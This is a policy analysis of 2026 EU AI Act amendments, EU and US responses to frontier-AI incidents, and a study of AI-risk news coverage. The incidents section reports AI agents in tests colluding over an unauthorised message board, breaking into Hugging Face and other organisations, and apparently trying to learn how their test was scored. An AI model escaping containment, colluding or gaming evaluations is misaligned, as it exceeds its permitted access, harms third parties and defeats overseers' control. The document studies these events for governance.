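The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. It removed machinery from the AI Act's direct control, but the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Medical devices, toys and lifts stayed in the Act, though the Commission can switch off duplicate AI requirements where these products' own safety laws already protect people equally well.

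The deal also restored two safeguards, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Companies that consider their system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, and anyone who uses sensitive personal data to look for bias must show that this is strictly necessary.

On 16 June the Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Only 49 members had abstained on the AI Act itself in 2024. The Council approved the amendments on 29 June, and they took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

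### Which duties changed?

The dates below come from the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
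| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced sexualised pictures of real people. It is the clearest case of lawmakers tightening the Act in 2026, and it deals with a present harm.

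The delay effectively exempts many high-risk systems. The Act doesn't apply to a system that was on the market before the rules take effect, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that begins selling a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. The main exception is for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

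Lawmakers also weakened some duties outright. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough; they only have to take measures that support this. An AI component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

The duties of companies that develop the most capable models did not change. The only change to the codes of practice is procedural. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal force through an implementing act, but it still assesses whether the code is adequate, and companies can still rely on it.

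The AI Office even gained some power. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by OpenAI, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its AI systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

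### Simplification or surrender?

Defenders of the omnibus say it makes the Act easier to follow without changing its purpose. When the Council adopted it, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, said it offered "greater legal certainty" and created the conditions for growth. In its statement on the May deal, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the Parliament stressed that the Act kept its main provisions and its risk-based approach.

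The missing standards justify some delay, but they do not explain why lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component or relaxed the duty to train staff.

Critics see the shift as a concession to business. In the spring of 2026, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the AI Office had still not set up the Advisory Forum, the only formal body that gives civil society a say in how officials carry out the Act. Applications had closed seven months earlier. They said the Commission had meanwhile tested the omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry. The outcome fits this criticism fairly well. European executives asked for a two-year delay and got 12 to 16 months, and machine makers got their exemption.

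The claim that Brussels yielded to Washington is harder to support. The United States did apply pressure, and Draghi said in his 2025 speech that Europe's reliance on it for defence was one reason given for accepting a trade deal largely on American terms. But many European companies and politicians already wanted lighter rules when his report appeared, two months before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. If American demands had decided the result, the most obvious beneficiaries would have been American developers of large models. Their duties remained, and the AI Office got more power over their products. The relief went mostly to companies that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European.

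This evidence concerns the text of the law. The Commission could still please Washington by enforcing the rules leniently, and the omnibus does not show whether it will.

### Why the Act is hard to undo

Other critics think the EU has changed far too little. Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, argued in Silicon Continent in autumn 2025 that the Act would keep useful products out of Europe. He described an American entrepreneur building a program that adapts lessons to what each child already knows. The entrepreneur told him that he would not sell it in the EU, where it would count as high-risk because it evaluates pupils and directs their learning.

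Garicano blamed the EU's failure to correct such mistakes on the way it works. Its budget is only about 1 per cent of the EU's national income, so officials who want to achieve something have little money to spend and write laws instead. A successful law also helps their careers. Members of the Parliament are happy to cooperate because legislating is their job, and national ministers like to be seen acting without having to fight interest groups at home. The people best placed to repeal a law are those who spent years negotiating it, and they would have to admit they were wrong.

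Garicano had seen no urgency about changing the Act and doubted that the Commission would correct itself. He was too pessimistic, since the omnibus came two months later and the EU amended the law in less than eight months. But he had also observed that earlier omnibus packages extended deadlines and reduced paperwork without changing the substance of the laws, and the AI package mostly did the same. The liability directive was easier to drop because it was still a proposal and didn't have to be repealed.

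His argument may also help explain why the rules for the most capable models survived. The Commission enforces those rules itself, whereas national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. An institution that gains influence through regulation has little reason to give up the rules it enforces.

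## How did Brussels and Washington respond to the AI incidents of 2026?

Four events in 2026 alarmed politicians in Europe and the United States at almost the same time. An American company built a model with unusual hacking ability, the US government cut foreigners off from it, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own) broke into another company's computers during a test, and a researcher resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone. Since both sides were reacting to the same news, their responses are easier to compare than laws written years apart. But Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies involved, are both American, so Brussels was dealing with foreign firms.

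### Mythos and the question of access

Anthropic's Claude Mythos quickly found thousands of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker into a program or network. Power grid operators could use such a model to find and repair weak points, but criminals could use it to find them first. Anthropic therefore shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. These organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month, as White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

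Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told the Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not given her office access to Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had granted the Commission access to its own new model. Sioli could not compel Anthropic to do the same, because her office's enforcement powers over the company began only in August. She could only hope that Anthropic, which had signed the Code of Practice, would keep its commitments if it released Mythos to the public.

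The full Parliament debated the model on 19 May. According to the Croatian news site tportal, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that AI could protect critical infrastructure or help people attack it, and promised to apply the AI Act and two cybersecurity laws as soon as possible. Sunčana Glavak, a centre-right Croatian member, argued that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Romana Jerković Kraljić, a Croatian Socialist, said that systems like Mythos were becoming a new weapon of geopolitical power. These speakers worried about what attackers might do with such models, but did not raise the possibility that developers might lose control of them.

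In June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Companies can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days early. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Commission's plan on AI and cybersecurity also covers access to models, and Sioli called it a blueprint for organising that access and choosing trusted users. Brussels and Washington both wanted to see dangerous models early, but Washington had much more influence over the companies that made them.

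### The June export order

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad, to require Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. This in effect forced the company to withdraw both models. It restored them on 1 July, after working to address the government's concerns. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

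Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Testing is formally voluntary under the executive order, but a company that has watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market will probably hesitate to refuse. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the system works. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding the details in early November.

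In Europe, the order raised concerns about dependence on the United States. When Anthropic appeared before the internal market committee on 14 July, the Dutch member Dirk Gotink said the order showed that the transatlantic partnership was "not as solid as we always expected it". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked how Anthropic would keep the model from being "weaponized for geopolitical gain".

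The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Van Sparrentak told Politico that Anthropic clearly didn't care about Europe. Altman had appeared in person before the US Senate three years earlier.

The American order restricted a capable model more drastically than anything the EU had imposed under the AI Act. But it controlled who could use the model and did nothing to make the model safer for Europeans, so their complaint was reasonable. The order also shows how one government's security measure can put a different issue on another's agenda. European politicians who fear losing access to American models have a new reason to want European ones, and it may be hard to build those both quickly and cautiously.

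### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation organisation METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three organisations during its own tests.

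These incidents were limited and temporary losses of control. For the first time, European officials had to respond to something similar to what the expert group had called very distant in 2018.

The Commission's first response was quick and mild. Officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had briefed them before going public, and that the incidents showed why developers had to monitor their models, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, as lawmakers had scheduled in 2024.

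The office prepared by adding 38 staff, as McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. It also had a new panel of 60 independent scientists and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks developers must address and refers to recent public concern about AI "acting outside human control".

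Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the new powers as a sequence that officials can escalate. In the most serious cases they can go a long way. The office can:

- demand documents and other information from a developer
- demand access to a model in order to test it
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

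The European Commission can also impose fines, but its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical dialogues with developers the "first tool of choice" and says that one important thing would not change in August.

The Commission became more demanding during the autumn. By 9 October it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them, according to finanzen.at's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and how many of those were in Europe.

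ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Because a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed, this is a serious weakness in a system that relies on companies to report their own failures.

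By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, according to people quoted in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

In the United States, the state of California went to court first. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). About a week earlier, Virkkunen had noted that several American states were investigating.

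### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exclusion for testing before release therefore applies.

A Commission official gave a partial answer, reported in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy, since an escaped model can do the same damage whether or not its developer meant to sell it. The legal argument is less secure, because the exclusion for testing depends on whether a company has put the model on the market, and a company does not sell a model by letting it escape. The exclusion does not cover tests "in real world conditions",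 which may help the Commission, but OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in an isolated environment.

The people quoted by Mint suggest another approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks stronger. Some duties clearly begin before release, because a developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is building one of the most advanced models. A company that underestimated what its agents could do in a test may also have underestimated the models it was already selling. The Commission would then investigate the company's safety process, using the attack as evidence, without having to prove that the test itself fell under the Act. Either approach could end up in court.

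### Coxon's resignation

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence without acting responsibly. He wrote on X that people who build AI firmly believe their models might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

The warning caused an uproar in much of the technology world but very little in Brussels. Politico, as relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, described the mood there as business as usual. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helps lead the Parliament's AI monitoring group, said that the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, also pointed to the existing law. Brando Benifei, who leads the group with McNamara, was less satisfied and wanted Europe to enforce the rules fully.

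The officials were right that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. But McNamara claimed too much. The Code of Practice lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk, so it offers modest protection against the scenario Coxon described. The AI Office had also held its enforcement powers for little more than a month.

Members planned to discuss the extinction warnings with the Commission on 30 September, as part of a regular review of how officials were carrying out the AI Act. This fits the general reaction in Brussels, which was to treat the warnings as a question about implementing an existing regulation.

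Virkkunen distinguished loss of control from extinction. On 25 August she told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considered loss of control one of the most serious security risks, according to Cakirtekin (2026). In October she said that companies' talk of extinction might be part of their marketing, and that current risks were mainly in cybersecurity. She also warned that terrorists might one day use powerful models to develop biological weapons. Her views on loss of control and extinction are compatible, since a system outside human control could disrupt hospitals or banks without threatening the species.

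### Von der Leyen asks developers to slow down

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen went further than her colleagues. In her annual speech to the Parliament on 16 September, she said it was time to "pace the frontier". *We Must Pace the Frontier* was the title of an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published four days earlier, in which he asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Musk and Altman supported him.

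Much of her argument was about hacking. She said that models in development would "allow hacking on a level we never thought possible" and would soon be in the hands of adversaries. She also warned about models that help build more capable versions of themselves, and treated the summer's escapes as a sign of worse to come. As in 2023, she appealed to the industry's authority: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

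In her 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen warned about extinction from AI and asked lawmakers to pass a law that was already nearly finished. In 2026, she instead called for slower AI development. This put her at odds with Trump, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026).

Von der Leyen's proposals were again much weaker than her language. She announced joint work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models and giving early warning of dangers, and said she would invite the leading companies to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts. She gave no date for that meeting, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*. She did not suggest that the AI Office might use its power to restrict a model, or propose a new law on self-improving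 AI.

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports a mixed response from members of the European Parliament, with sceptics pointing out that most leading developers are based elsewhere. That limits what the EU can do, but less than the sceptics imply, because it can require slower or more careful releases as a condition of access to its market. It cannot easily control how fast a company in San Francisco trains a model for its own use, and self-improvement could happen there before any release.

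Von der Leyen also said that Europe did not need to develop the most advanced technology to gain the most from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. The shift made her position easier to hold, because Europe would lose less from a slowdown among American developers if it plans to profit by using AI in factories and hospitals.

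### From "hoax" to task force

Trump had given a very different answer on 14 September, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Other US officials argued that slowing down would help China. Yet in June the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. These positions are less contradictory than they look, because officials can treat a model as a dangerous weapon in foreign hands without believing that it could escape everyone's control.

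The president's tone then changed several times:

- On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.
- In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
- On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

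The change was real but mostly rhetorical, since Trump offered no binding rule on how companies should develop models. A task force under an intelligence chief puts AI risk on the government's agenda and presents it as a national-security problem. The timing suggests that the November elections and public alarm after Coxon's resignation played some part, though neither has been shown to be the cause.

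### "The Terminator isn't coming"

Some of the firmest opposition to the alarm came from Europe's technology industry. Politico reported the objections in late September, and the Greek site Enikos.gr (2026) relayed its report. James Wise, a partner at the investment firm Balderton Capital and chair of Britain's state AI fund, complained that the debate had sunk to whether the Terminator was coming. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a British AI company, wanted people to spend more time making existing rules work and less on theoretical risks. Max Junestrand, head of the legal software company Legora, said much of the talk about the hacking incidents was marketing.

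Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who helped stop the WannaCry attack of 2017, argued that the OpenAI incident was an ordinary failure of containment. He said OpenAI knew its model was good at exploiting software flaws and prompted it to do so with reduced safeguards. In his account, the company then put too few barriers between the agents and the internet, failed to separate the agents properly, and did not watch them closely enough to step in.

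Hutchins is persuasive about the cause, but his account does not make the incident less worrying. If a leading company could not contain agents it knew to be good at hacking, there is little reason to assume it will contain more capable ones. His diagnosis also supports the AI Act's requirement that developers assess such dangers and protect against them. The marketing explanation is weaker. Companies may exaggerate what their products can do, but these disclosures exposed OpenAI to a lawsuit and both firms to a European investigation.

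Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, also saw serious risks but objected to a new panic every other week. His position was closer to Virkkunen's than to the investors'. European officials who played down the risk of extinction generally did not deny that AI was making cyberattacks more dangerous.

### Liability returns

The Parliament took up the subject again on 22 October in a debate on global AI governance. Members of several parties wanted talks with both the United States and China. The German Green Sergey Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like arms control treaties. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed compulsory testing before release and international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

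Members disagreed, however, about European law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive a big mistake and wanted the directive back. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger, saying that people hold the manufacturer liable if one explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and conservatives both belong to von der Leyen's majority, so the split makes a new law harder to pass.

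Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He was defending his own institution, but Mügge and Saari had given much the same explanation for the directive's withdrawal.

This is a good example of Kingdon's observation that advocates attach old solutions to new problems. The directive would have helped victims prove that a company's fault had harmed them. Hugging Face hardly needs that help, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development, which fits the events of July better. Altman has also suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

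### A treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation

On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution that calls for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Members want the EU to take a leading role. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times.

In 2017 the Parliament had removed a warning about humanity's control over AI from its robotics resolution, but now a large majority was comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The call for a treaty was a small part of a text mainly about AI in elections, public administration and the EU's own institutions. Members also asked for electoral law reform, a right to one's own likeness and an "AI observatory" inside the Parliament. The constitutional affairs committee had backed the proposal in early October, and such reports usually take months to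 prepare, so the summer's incidents may have strengthened the demand for a treaty without creating it.

The resolution is not binding, and the Parliament cannot negotiate treaties. Nuclear-style controls would also be hard to apply to AI. Inspectors can track uranium and look for enrichment plants, but anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it. An AI treaty would probably require inspectors to monitor the large computing centres where companies train models. The United States has many of these centres and opposes strong regulation.

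### The Dublin summit

The next day, the leaders of the 27 member states met in Dublin for their first summit on AI, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, warned the leaders that AI might outgrow human control. He put the risk of eventual human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told them that Europe had the talent and technology to lead the AI race but needed speed and money.

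Mensch seems to have had more effect. Von der Leyen called for faster adoption of AI and said Europe's technological sovereignty would require at least 500 billion euros of investment (AFP, via Boursorama, 2026). The slowdown she had asked for two months earlier was in American companies' development of more powerful models, so it does not conflict with her call for European companies to adopt existing models sooner.

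Estonia and Finland made the most specific safety proposal, a common EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. The leaders took no major decision on it, and nobody had expected one from an informal meeting. Infocom (2026), a Greek technology publication, reports that the leaders also discussed children's rights, elections, cybersecurity and international cooperation on advanced systems, and will return to AI on 5 February 2027.

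Other crises limited the attention the leaders gave AI. The organisers had added Ukraine as a second main topic after American envoys arrived in Dublin to meet President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, according to The Indian Express. Andris Kulbergs, the Latvian prime minister, said on arrival that there were much more important things than AI. Politico reported, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, that the leaders soon moved on to the familiar question of who should represent Europe in peace talks. In less than a day, AI had lost momentum in the way Princen and Rhinard described for issues raised from above.

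### What differed, and what changed in law

Washington acted faster when it chose to act. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its restrictions on Anthropic in less than three weeks, while the Commission was still preparing formal proceedings more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission was slower partly for legal reasons, since the AI Office had no enforcement powers until August and a case that could end in a large fine has to survive a challenge in court. The American order was quick partly because officials explained so little of it. Brussels did speak quickly, though, with von der Leyen responding to the September alarm only two days after Trump did.

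Brussels and Washington framed the incidents more similarly than their rhetoric suggests. Officials on both sides mostly treated advanced AI as a cybersecurity problem. The Americans also raised competition with China, and the Europeans raised dependence on the United States. The Commission regularly mentioned loss of control because the law it was enforcing already covered it. Extinction remained marginal in official discussion in both capitals, because officials in Brussels thought the risk was speculative or already dealt with and the US president at first rejected it outright.

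In Europe, the incidents came up mainly in the Commission and in parliamentary debates, and reached heads of government only in November. In the United States, they came up in the White House, a trade ministry, a state court case and an election campaign in which both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. European leaders had no comparable electoral reason to take a position.

None of the four events had led to a new binding EU rule on advanced AI by early December. The enforcement powers came from a timetable set in 2024, and the November resolution was only a request. The United States passed no federal statute. It gained a voluntary testing framework, but it is unclear how voluntary the framework is in practice. The AI Act may have reduced the pressure for new European rules, because officials could answer each warning by pointing to it. That answer is fair where the law applies, but it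 is weakest for models still in testing, which are exempt. The summer's incidents involved such models, and EU lawmakers have not since voted to narrow the exemption.

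## Do European news media give AI risk less coverage than American media?

The most direct comparison suggests they do not. Between 2022 and 2024, British and American news outlets reported harms from AI in almost the same share of their AI articles. When European outlets wrote about those harms, they mentioned existential risk, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, slightly more often than North American outlets did. But these figures come from English-language outlets, so "Europe" mostly means Britain. Researchers know much less about newspapers in German, French or Italian.

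### The 27-country study

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched GDELT, a public database of online news, for 41 terms such as "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT" and "driverless car". This produced about 1.2 million links, which they narrowed down in several steps:

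1. They kept only national news outlets, which left 235,636 links.
2. They kept only outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, and dropped satire and conspiracy sites. This left 163,314 links.
3. They tried to download the articles and obtained 42,853, from 168 outlets in 27 countries.
4. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles.
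5. The model assigned each harm to a category. The researchers combined these into 12 broad categories and analysed the six that the model detected most reliably.

Nearly three quarters of the links could not be downloaded because the articles were behind paywalls or sign-up pages or had disappeared. The sample still includes some subscription newspapers, including the *New York Times* and *The Times* of London. The paper does not break down the losses by country, so they may have distorted the European and American figures to different degrees.

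The study's percentages are shares of the articles that report at least one harm from AI. In Europe, about one in eleven of these articles (9.0 per cent) mentioned existential risk. Existential risk appeared in a much smaller share of all AI articles.

Across all 27 countries, existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent of the articles that reported a harm. About half mentioned what the researchers call societal risks, such as lost jobs, deception and election interference, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related risks, mainly privacy and discrimination. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch has argued that talk of extinction makes harms such as discrimination look small. If so, such talk had not pushed those harms out of the news by 2024. However, the study counts only mentions, so a front-page warning about extinction is given the same weight as a sentence near the end of a product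 review.

### Which countries make up "Europe"

Allaham and colleagues list how many articles they downloaded from each country. The European ones are:

| Country | Articles | Share of European articles |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4,846 | 68.4% |
| Ireland | 1,320 | 18.6% |
| Malta | 359 | 5.1% |
| Germany | 253 | 3.6% |
| France | 217 | 3.1% |
| Bulgaria | 54 | 0.8% |
| Italy | 26 | 0.4% |
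| Iceland | 6 | 0.1% |

More than two thirds of the articles came from Britain, which left the EU in 2020 and is not governed by the AI Act. Germany, France, Bulgaria and Italy supplied 550 articles, or about 8 per cent, and none came from Spain, Poland, the Netherlands or Sweden. In North America, 91 per cent of the articles came from the United States and the rest from Canada.

The average is almost no guide to the European mainland, because so few of the articles come from there. It could be 9.0 per cent whether none or 20 per cent of the harm-related articles from Germany, France, Bulgaria and Italy mentioned existential risk. The rate in the other European countries would have to be 9.8 per cent in the first case and 8.1 per cent in the second.

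Even these 550 articles may be a poor guide to what Germans or Italians read. Most Germans get their news in German, and an English-language news site in Germany probably writes largely for foreigners. Such a site may also follow British and American debates more closely than a regional newspaper does. The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement both came from American organisations and appeared in English, so its editors could use them without translation.

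A search in English can also miss local scandals. Allaham and colleagues mention the Dutch child benefits affair, which investigative journalists helped expose, as an example of reporting on harmful algorithms. Most of the coverage in the Netherlands would have been in Dutch.

### How large is the difference?

European articles had higher figures in all five categories for which the paper gives both regional percentages.

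| Category | Europe | North America | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal risks | 52.2% | 50.9% | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 34.3% | 32.9% | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 16.0% | 14.1% | 1.9 | 1.13 |
| Content safety risks, such as abusive images | 11.5% | 7.6% | 3.9 | 1.51 |
| Existential risks | 9.0% | 6.7% | 2.3 | 1.34 |

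The European share for existential risk is 2.3 percentage points, or 34 per cent, higher than the North American one. Part of this gap may reflect European articles that mention more kinds of harm, perhaps because they are longer. The five European percentages add up to 123.0 and the North American ones to 112.2. Existential risk makes up 7.3 per cent of the European total and 6.0 per cent of the North American one, which reduces the European lead to about 23 per cent.

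Could the difference be chance? The usual test for two percentages is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of articles in the two groups, and p is the share in both groups combined. A z above 1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The paper does not report how many harm-related articles each region had. A later study by the same team, which uses the same downloaded articles for six of the countries, reports 2,114 for Britain and 7,983 for the United States. Using these two counts for the regions leaves out Ireland, Canada and the smaller countries, so the test is slightly stricter than necessary. The combined share is 7.2 per cent, and dividing the difference between the regions by its standard error gives z = 0.023 ÷ 0.0063, or about 3.6. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer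 than one in a thousand samples. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 1.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

This result is less secure than it looks because the test treats every article as independent. Articles in one newspaper share editors and reporters, and the *Guardian* alone supplied 38 per cent of the British articles. In both countries, outlets averaged about 116 harm-related articles each. With groups that large, a correlation of only about .02 between articles from the same outlet would make the difference statistically insignificant.

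The language model, GPT-4o, also misclassified some harms. The researchers checked it against 1,060 harms they had labelled by hand, including 38 existential ones. It found 36 of the 38 but also put about 12 other harms in that category, so both regional figures may be somewhat too high. The comparison is still valid if the model made similar errors on European and American articles, but the paper does not report separate error rates.

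### Why might the British figure be higher?

The mix of outlets is one likely reason, because a reporter covering a chipmaker's share price has less reason to mention human extinction than one covering a government summit. Six business outlets (Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider, CNBC, Benzinga and Fox Business) supplied 36 per cent of the American articles on AI's harms. Four general newspapers (the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph*, the *Independent* and *The Times*) supplied 72 per cent of the British ones.

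Other research suggests that the type of newspaper matters. A Dutch study by Maurice Vergeer, cited by Allaham and colleagues, found that business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI than national ones. Bruinsma and colleagues cite an analysis of English-language news which found that American coverage of generative AI focused more on business, and British and Australian coverage more on regulation and security. A fairer test would compare only general newspapers.

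Outlets' political leanings explain much less. Across the whole sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their harm-related articles, and left-leaning outlets did so in 6.8 per cent. Right-leaning outlets published 12.1 per cent of the European articles and about 6 per cent of the American ones. This larger share would raise the European average by only about 0.1 percentage points.

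Britain also hosted the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which British newspapers would have covered as domestic politics. This could account for part of the difference, but the study does not give the monthly figures needed to check whether coverage rose around the summit.

### What counts as existential risk?

The existential category is both wider and narrower than catastrophic risk. It covers human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and the researchers' examples include loss of control over AI that leads to war, and AI systems that act against human interests. But they put help with building chemical or biological weapons under content safety, along with hate speech and pornography. They put cyberattacks under legal risks, along with copyright and discrimination. An article about terrorists using a chatbot to start a pandemic might not count as existential. Europe's higher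 figure is therefore evidence about coverage of extinction and loss of control, but much weaker evidence about coverage of catastrophic misuse.

The paper also appears to contain a copying error. Its printed instructions to GPT-4o define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, which nearly repeats the definition of ethical risks. The model still found almost all of the existential harms in the test sample, so either it received the correct definition or the category's name was enough for it to identify them.

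### The six-country follow-up

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reuses the articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. Because none of these countries is in the EU, the study is useful mainly for comparing Britain with the United States.

This time, the researchers used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels with an average F1 score of .90 out of 1, compared with .60 in the earlier study. F1 combines the share of the right items a model finds with the share of its choices that are correct.

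British and American articles differed most on malicious use, which includes disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. It appeared in 38.0 per cent of the British articles and 31.1 per cent of the American ones. The same test as above gives z = 6.0, although the problem of shared newsrooms applies again.

The order was reversed for the safety and failures of AI systems, the category that includes loss of control. The American figure was 20.1 per cent and the British figure was 18.9 per cent, a difference that is not statistically significant (z = 1.2). The category also covers systems that are unreliable or hard to explain, so it can include a chatbot that gives bad medical advice as well as one that escapes its developer's control. This result does not contradict the earlier one, because the two studies measured different things.

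In the United States, outlets with different politics covered different risks within this category. According to Allaham and colleagues, left-leaning outlets tended to write about AI that lacked ability or broke easily, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control. Both also wrote about political misuse, but right-leaning outlets feared that the government would make AI "woke", while left-leaning ones feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. Two outlets with the same percentage may therefore give their readers different reasons to worry.

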